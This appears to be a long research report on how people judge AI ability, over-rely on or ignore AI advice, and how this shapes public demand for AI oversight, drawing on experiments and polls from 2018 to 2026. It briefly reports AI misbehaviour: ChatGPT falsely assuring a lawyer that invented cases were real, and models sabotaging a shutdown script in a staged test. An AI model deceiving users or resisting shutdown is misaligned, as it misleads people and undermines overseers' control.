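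Hopes for a technology need not match estimates of its power. Superforecasters gave AI's achievements the lowest probabilities in the 2022 tournament, yet in LEAP's 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. The tournament and the survey did not have exactly the same participants. The evidence that the public expects less of AI's abilities than experts do comes from LEAP's capability questions, which people had to answer with numbers or dates.

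### Investment and revenue

AI companies' revenue has exceeded most forecasts. The AI Digest group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests that an outdated starting figure caused some of the error, but many forecasters had also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually rose almost fivefold.

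In 2026, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of December, but the two had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, but suspects that this was too high.

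These sales are the best argument against calling AI investment a bubble, meaning prices far above what future profits can justify. Customers are spending much more on AI products than well-informed people expected. Some LEAP forecasters add that AI agents will let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring more staff.

Others on the panel attribute the high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Revenue is not profit, and these companies must pay for computers long before they know how much computing customers will want. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when he expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. Some of the money invested also returns to the investor as sales. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI,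 which buys Nvidia's chips. If growth slowed, several companies would suffer at once. Competitors may also force prices down, which would benefit customers instead of shareholders.

Strong test results cannot settle this dispute, because an investor also has to judge how good AI will become, how much of its value its makers can keep, and whether the share price already reflects all of that. DEC's expert system did useful work in the 1980s while investors in Lisp machines lost their money. Railways were a sound idea in the 1840s, but many of their British shareholders went bankrupt. In late 2025 the leading AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that this figure would be $13 million or less in 2026 and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more.

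## 2022 to 2026: how misjudged ability changes reliance on AI

Chatbot users have to decide within seconds whether to act on an answer, often without being able to check it. They act on some wrong answers and ignore some right ones. Experiments since 2022 explain much of how this happens, and they suggest that long experience with a system does not reliably prevent these mistakes.

### How people infer ability from a few answers

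People expect an AI's abilities to be related in the way a colleague's are, so they infer from one answer how it will do on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these inferences. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Mistakes influenced them more than successes. A program trained on the judgements put the chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

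The researchers then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight real models. After seeing Meta's Llama 2 solve an economics problem, for example, people became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong.

The comparison took account of how costly a mistake would be. Let *b* be a person's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the model will answer correctly:

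score = *b* if the model is right, and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong

A large α means trusting a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one. A person with α = 1 should use the model whenever *b* is above 50%, and one with α = 99 only when *b* is above 99%. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest average score of the eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca, a small, much weaker model, had the lowest, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the highest score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, but people also expected it to succeed on questions it got wrong.

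The difference at the 99% threshold is small, and the expectations in this comparison are the trained program's predictions. Participants also did not know which model they were judging, and someone who had used GPT-4 for a month might have expected something different. The result is better evidence that a stronger model can mislead people than that it usually does.

### Confident wording

Chatbots rarely state how likely an answer is to be right, so people infer it from how the answer reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 Americans to read answers and explanations from three models and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Participants could not see the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, which is a measure of the model's confidence.

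To compare the models' internal probabilities with the participants' confidence, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 75% to 78% for the internal probabilities and 59% to 60% for the participants. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

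Participants also trusted answers to multiple-choice questions too much. This was partly due to the study's design, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only about half of the set right. In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

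Most of this research used English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three other languages. Participants saw a hard trivia question and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers separately counted how often models were wrong when they used strongly confident wording. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o, the most accurate model they tested.

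| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident opening | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded confident | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Expected chance of relying on a confident wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, which might have protected Japanese speakers, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where expressions like "I think" are a normal form of politeness. The product is only an estimate of over-reliance, because the two rows come from different questions and nobody in the trivia experiment saw an actual answer. Rathi and colleagues also had to instruct the models to express certainty or doubt. Without that instruction, models mostly give plain statements, and earlier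 research found that people rely on those even more.

### The consultants' experiment

In 2023 a team led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks typical of consulting on a product launch, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

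The researchers had also designed a task to be just beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on its brands. The spreadsheet looked complete but led to the wrong conclusion unless the reader noticed certain details in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 70% of those using GPT-4.

The two kinds of task looked about equally hard, so consultants could not easily tell that GPT-4 would help with one and mislead them on the other. Because the researchers designed the second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, the experiment shows how much over-reliance can hurt performance on such a task, but not how often consultants face one.

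### Programmers who felt faster

Like the consultants, experienced programmers in a trial by METR misjudged their own work, and did not know that they were slow. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use AI.

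The table converts the results into minutes for a job that would take an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists and machine-learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

Sixteen developers judging their own daily work believed that AI had shortened their working time by 20%, when it had lengthened it by 19%. Because the sample was small, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

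Screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. When using AI, the developers spent less time writing code and more time writing instructions, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI little to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other settings or later models.

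In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, developers underestimated how much the tool helped them. They built a simple, self-contained program 56% faster with it but, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), estimated their gain at about 35%. The task suited Copilot, unlike the work in METR's study, where developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

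### Whether the slowdown still holds

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and its main difficulty was finding developers willing to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the results an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

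METR (2026) thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The lower pay of $50 an hour, down from $150, may have discouraged others from joining.

METR later used a different design for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which everyone tried to speed up the same model-training program. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had AI, so the pilot measures the improvement between the two models but does not show how either compares with working alone.

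*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

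The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects programmers in late 2026. But no later trial has shown that programmers have become better at judging its effect. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, because AI also leads people to take on quick jobs that matter little. Looking back, the respondents put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial that spring had measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven respondents who claimed the largest gains, and was confident that both had overstated them.

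MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI write much more code, but the amount of new software they release does not rise as much. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research that found an early gain in speed and a lasting rise in code complexity. Programmers see the new code immediately but may not face the work of maintaining it for months.

### Courts, medicine and news

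In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. He testified that he had thought of it as a "super search engine", which is close to what 45% of Americans still believed in 2025. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions involving such material, and it had passed 500 entries by November 2025. The list contains only inventions that somebody noticed, and it has grown partly because judges and opposing lawyers are checking more carefully.

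A medical experiment from Oxford found over-reliance and under-reliance in the same conversations. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of symptoms and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Given the descriptions directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a comparison group that mostly used search engines. Participants using the models often left out important symptoms and did not always accept the right condition when a model suggested it. A model's high score on a medical test was therefore a poor guide to how well patients would do with it. The models date from 2024, but newer ones would still depend on what patients tell them.

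In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one study counted answers and the other counted people. People who trust summaries in general may also still check the important ones. The broadcasters had an interest in the result because they compete with AI assistants for audiences. Even so, the rate of major inaccuracies is high enough that trusting the answers completely is a mistake.

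### When people reject better advice

People can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make predictions, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their bonus would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the model's. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

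Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the reverse, which they named algorithm appreciation. In one experiment people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The researchers measured how far the advice moved them:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved their estimates 45% of the way toward advice they thought came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way when they thought the same advice came from other people. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds and was advised 160 would move to 149 in the first case and 146 in the second. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, relied less on algorithms' advice than ordinary participants did, and this made them less accurate.

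Logg's and Dietvorst's findings mostly concern different situations. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's became averse to it after watching it make mistakes. People are also more likely to prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's than to their own. Later experiments found that people trust algorithms more for tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data, than for tasks that seem personal, such as recommending a joke. Someone can therefore accept a chatbot's arithmetic but reject its marriage advice, and can stop using it after one absurd reply.

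People may be less averse to chatbots than to older algorithms, because a fluent wrong answer often does not look like a mistake. A forecast of 80 is visibly wrong when the result is 60, but a court case invented by a chatbot reads like a real one.

Doctors under-relied on GPT-4 in an American trial published in 2024. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it may have come from how the doctors phrased their questions, because many had little practice with GPT-4, while the researchers had carefully written the instructions it received when working alone.

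Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues also lowered their accuracy by overruling the models. They answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's choice and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

Ignoring a model's advice can be reasonable. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were already fairly sure of an answer did not become more accurate after seeing a model's answer. People who said they were certain were right 81% of the time, while the models were right on only about two-thirds of the questions, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

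A 2024 review of 106 experiments, led by Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse. It tended to fall short when the AI was stronger and to do better when the person was. People who know a subject well can probably tell when to ignore the AI, while those who know less overrule it at the wrong times.

### What reduces the error

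**Stating uncertainty** helps people judge an AI's answers if the stated confidence is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues had models write answers that sounded unsure, fairly sure or sure, then analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. People's ratings of how likely the answers were to be right became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions did not improve, since a person who learns that an answer is doubtful may not know a better one, and the rules did not allow looking it up.

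Sun and colleagues found that showing people a model's confidence estimate can make them more overconfident. Participants who saw only a model's answer became more accurate by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, rose by another 4.2. When they also saw the model's confidence estimate, accuracy did not rise significantly further, but overconfidence rose by 7.6 points. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20% to 60%, so their estimates misled participants. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used were more reliable than these stated estimates, which probably explains why the two remedies had different results.

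Explanations often fail to help people judge whether an AI is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A 2025 experiment with 308 people found the same for language models, although people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation helps readers who can find the flaw in it, but most readers take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

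In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think first by having them decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked the most effective ones least. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot therefore has little reason to adopt these designs.

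**Training** in how to use AI can make people less accurate. In the Harvard experiment, some of the consultants received an overview of how to use GPT-4 well. On the task beyond the model's ability, 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 without the overview. The overview may have made them more willing to trust the model. Teaching people where a particular system fails looks more promising. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues reported in 2023 that teaching people short rules about when to rely on a program, with worked examples, can make people and program more accurate together. However, someone has to find those rules first, and a new version of the program may make them obsolete.

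Practice needs feedback to be useful. METR's 16 developers finished about 15 jobs each, some with AI and some without, and still mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time, because in their ordinary work they could not see how long the same job would have taken the other way. In METR's 2026 survey, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about the earlier result had made them more realistic, but they may also have overcorrected or do work that suits AI less. Feedback can also make people rely on a model too little, as it did when Dietvorst's participants abandoned a good model after seeing its mistakes.

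### Whether better models solve the problem

Suppose a user asks a model 100 questions. It gets 20 wrong and she catches half of the mistakes, so she acts on ten wrong answers. She is better off with the next model, which gets only two in 100 wrong, even though she has stopped checking and acts on both. But if she gives it ten times as much work, she acts on 20 wrong answers, and some will concern decisions she would never have trusted to the older model.

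Rathi and colleagues' estimates show the first of these effects. In English, the estimated chance of relying on a confident wrong answer was 25% for a small Llama model and 7.5% for GPT-4o. But the researchers assumed that people rely equally on confident wording from any model, so these figures cannot show whether people become less careful as models improve.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua on 181 professional recruiters suggests that people pay less attention when the AI helping them is better. The recruiters assessed job applications with AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, so the loss of attention outweighed the gain in the quality of advice. A recruiter who knows that the program is often wrong has a reason to read the application.

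Epoch AI found that office workers kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with at most minor edits, though only 6% without any change. The light editing might mean that the work was good or that workers didn't check it closely. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Workers probably choose easier tasks for AI than Epoch AI did, so they may be right to accept most of the results.

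The remaining mistakes also become harder to find, because a stronger model makes fewer obvious ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who was supervising an AI coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation in its work. The program had passed its numerical tests, so a supervisor who didn't know the physics would have had no reason to look further.

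## 2018 to 2026: perceived ability and public demand for oversight

Polls since 2018 give some support to the idea that people who believe AI is very capable want the strictest controls on it. The polls also show that people want AI controlled because they fear for their jobs, distrust AI companies or worry about how others will use it.

### What Americans expected in 2018

In June 2018 YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for researchers at the University of Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked them when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person does them today. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of this by 2028. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter on these forecasts, combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had used for AI researchers,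 and found that the public expected a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the AI researchers.

The researchers had answered a harder question, about machines that outperform every person at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference explained a gap of 35 years, and it probably explains only part of it. The public's forecast was too early in any case, because the definition they were given includes physical work such as nursing and plumbing. Since then, the public has come to expect slower progress than experts do.

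More Americans supported developing high-level machine intelligence than opposed it, by 31% to 27%, even though they expected it soon. Support for developing AI in general was higher, at 41%, with 22% opposed. People who expected high-level machine intelligence to help humanity were more likely to support it, with a strong correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. About 34% expected it to harm humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", a category that mentioned possible human extinction, while 26% expected it to do good.

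The survey's best-known result is that 82% agreed that AI or robots "require careful management", while 6% disagreed. In the European Union, 88% had agreed with a similar statement in 2017. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to judge AI, robots or both, and the answers hardly differed. But most people would want many things managed carefully, so the question measures general caution and provides little evidence of what people thought AI could do.

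### The call for a pause in 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. YouGov told Americans about the letter and found that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question, 51% were in favour. Such a large difference within weeks suggests that many people had no settled view.

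That year, the Sentience Institute asked instead about the pace of AI development. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of Americans thought it was too fast and 2.5% too slow, while 19% were unsure.

The clearest change in opinion came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited.

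| Date | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 points when chatbots became famous, then stayed level for three years, while METR's time horizons for the leading models rose from a few minutes to several hours. If concern followed ability closely, it should have kept rising. But the question does not measure how concerned people are, so those already concerned may have become much more so.

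*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that between 2022 and 2023, support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican local officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic ones. It also found that party affiliation influenced the policies officials preferred more than the effects they expected AI to have.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Several organisations polled Americans that month. The table compares the questions three of them asked about pace.

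| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | What should AI companies do? (four options) | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems |
| AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Politico | Is AI advanced enough that development should pause outright? | 48% agreed |

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the Politico figure. It is much higher than the 30% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), probably because Quinnipiac also gave respondents the option of a slowdown, which many people who agreed to Politico's pause might have preferred. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

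The share of people who say AI is advancing too fast has probably risen since 2023, when 49% said so in the Sentience Institute's survey. That figure is not directly comparable with AP-NORC's, because the Sentience Institute let people say they were unsure and AP-NORC's answers leave almost no room for that. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% chose "not sure" in February. Among people with an opinion, about 60% said "too fast" in 2023, 75% in Pew's February poll and 65% in AP-NORC's September poll. These polls cannot show whether the share rose or fell during 2026.

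In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still be somewhat concerned about it. Politico asked about likelihood, and about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were almost certain that it could.

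The 2018 survey asked people to pick the one result they expected, so the 12% who chose the worst outcome can't be compared directly with these far higher figures. A person who sees a 30% chance of destruction and a 70% chance of great benefits would have chosen a good outcome in 2018 but would probably count as worried in 2026.

Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 91% thought it important that the country establish guardrails. Most of this demand for control therefore does not depend on believing that machines will develop their own aims.

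*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on both, but 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

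### The survey that tested people's knowledge

Unlike most polls, the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults tested whether respondents knew what AI can do. The consultancy Bryson Gillette carried it out in September and October 2025. The survey listed 16 abilities and asked people whether AI already had each one, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) sorted respondents into three groups by their number of right answers: high (12 to 16), moderate (8 to 11) and low (7 or fewer).

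Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, and that it could not run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people. Fewer still knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

| View | High (24% of adults) | Moderate (61%) | Low (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, advanced AI is very likely to do significant harm | 67% | 52% | 30% |
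| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Never develop expert-level AI, or only after confirming that it is safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Develop it through normal business or as fast as possible | 18% | 16% | 21% |

"Expert-level" here means AI that works on its own as well as skilled specialists across many fields, and "superhuman" means AI far better than the best people at almost all mental work. High scorers were the most likely to see the dangers and to want restrictions. The low group had only about 300 people, but differences of more than 20 points are too large to be due to chance in a group that size.

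People who described themselves as knowledgeable had different views from people who scored well. Unrestricted development was supported by 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 52% of those who worked in AI, and 39% of both daily users and low scorers. Heavy regulation was still popular with all these groups, because respondents could support more than one approach.

There are several reasons to doubt the simplest interpretation, which is that knowing what AI can do makes people want more control over it, while using it or working on it makes them more relaxed.

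The institute that paid for the survey wants tighter controls, and respondents gave most of these opinions after reading descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. The description of superhuman AI mentioned benefits and risks, and said that many researchers believed it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Since everyone read the same text, the description cannot easily explain why high and low scorers differed.

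The quiz is more of a problem. Respondents were marked correct for saying that AI can't experience genuine emotions, although no accepted test could show this. The shutdown item is also open to dispute. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models had sabotaged a script meant to switch them off, but this happened in a staged test, and a well-informed person might reasonably have answered that ordinary chatbots don't do this. The items about deception and resisting shutdown are also directly about dangers, so people who have read about such behaviour will score higher and worry more, even if they know no more than others about AI's general abilities.

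A total score also doesn't show the direction of people's mistakes. Suppose Tom thinks AI can already run a company and has feelings, while Ana thinks it cannot deceive anyone or translate well. Both lose points, Tom for overestimating AI and Ana for underestimating it. To test whether perceived ability drives the demand for control, the institute would need to compare people like Tom with people like Ana, but the published results don't separate them.

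Some of the low scorers may have answered carelessly. Careless answers would produce a low score and lukewarm opinions on everything, and low scorers did see less benefit and less danger in AI than others did. They also supported an immediate pause more than almost any other approach, while 39% of them supported unrestricted development.

Part of the apparent effect of knowledge may be due to age. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, over a third of the low scorers were under 35, and older people in this survey were more cautious about expert-level AI. The published tables do not adjust for age, so they do not establish that teaching people about AI would make them want more regulation. The survey does suggest that worry is not limited to people who know little about AI. Among low scorers too, those who wanted expert-level AI stopped or proven safe outnumbered those who wanted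 it to go ahead by more than two to one.

### Experiments that tried to change beliefs

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving randomly chosen participants information about AI and comparing their views with those of the other participants. In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2018 survey, ran such an experiment with 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), one group received no forecast, while the others read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group.

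The nearer dates did not raise support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found more concern about unemployment than in the group without a forecast, but the same policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, taken individually, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because it sounded more credible.

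This experiment is the most direct evidence against the idea that people who expect powerful AI sooner will demand more from government. But the forecasts barely changed how soon people expected job losses, so it is weak evidence of what people would want if they expected those losses soon. The policies it covered were also about help for workers, and someone who rejects a basic income may still want safety tests for AI.

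In part of a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, people read different messages about competition with China over military AI. Information about the risks of an arms race slightly lowered support for spending more on military AI, but a message about AI's threat to humanity made no difference.

A talk at Harvard had a much larger effect on its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk to humanity from advanced AI, if nothing restrained its development, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, and people who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. However, the attendees had chosen to hear a talk on the danger, and there was no comparison group. They gave their second answers right after the talk, so the effect may have faded within weeks.

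Using AI can increase support for government action without making people more afraid for themselves. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more, but they also gave more support to progressive social policies. Perhaps using the program convinced them that it would change other people's work.

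### Jobs and distrust

Fear of job losses is the most obvious rival explanation for the demand for control. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about harms in people's own lives, such as lost work or damage to mental health, raise concern more effectively than messages about extinction. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that knowledge of AI was limited, while pessimism about jobs and demand for government action were widespread.

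This explanation partly depends on perceived ability. A truck driver who fears losing his job to a machine must think that it can drive or soon will be able to. But he need not think that it can do anything else, and he could be right about its ability to drive while being wrong about its ability to do mathematics.

People can distrust AI companies whatever they think of AI's abilities. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which used the Sentience Institute's 2023 data on 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted the government more or saw greater risks were more likely to favour regulation, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to want restrictions. In Germany, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended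 strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate.

People may also want controls because they think a system is worse than its makers claim. American regulators investigated Tesla's Autopilot because drivers trusted it too much, and a patient who has seen a chatbot invent a drug dose may want strict rules for medical AI. Strong support for regulation in a poll therefore does not show whether people overrate or underrate the machines.

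### Whether alarm is a form of hype

Some critics regard warnings of catastrophe as another way of overrating AI. A company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into threats. When the pause letter appeared, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrot" paper accused it of "fearmongering and AI hype", and argued that it drew attention to imagined digital minds and away from harm that companies were already doing. Critics also say that strict licensing would benefit large companies, because small competitors could not afford it.

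The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from immediate harms is the easiest to test. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, false information or lost jobs, which they still considered more pressing. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes had herself called the catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom", so she had no obvious wish to defend those who warn of them. The experiments tested only brief exposure to headlines, and they cannot show whether legislators with limited time neglect one danger for another.

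It is harder to settle whether AI leaders' warnings are a form of marketing. Companies gain from a reputation for powerful technology, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2. But warnings can also invite regulation and frighten customers, which is why IBM's marketing staff wanted less talk of thinking machines in about 1960. Some of the people who warn have nothing to sell, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were using their warnings as a marketing stunt, but the public has no special knowledge of executives' motives.

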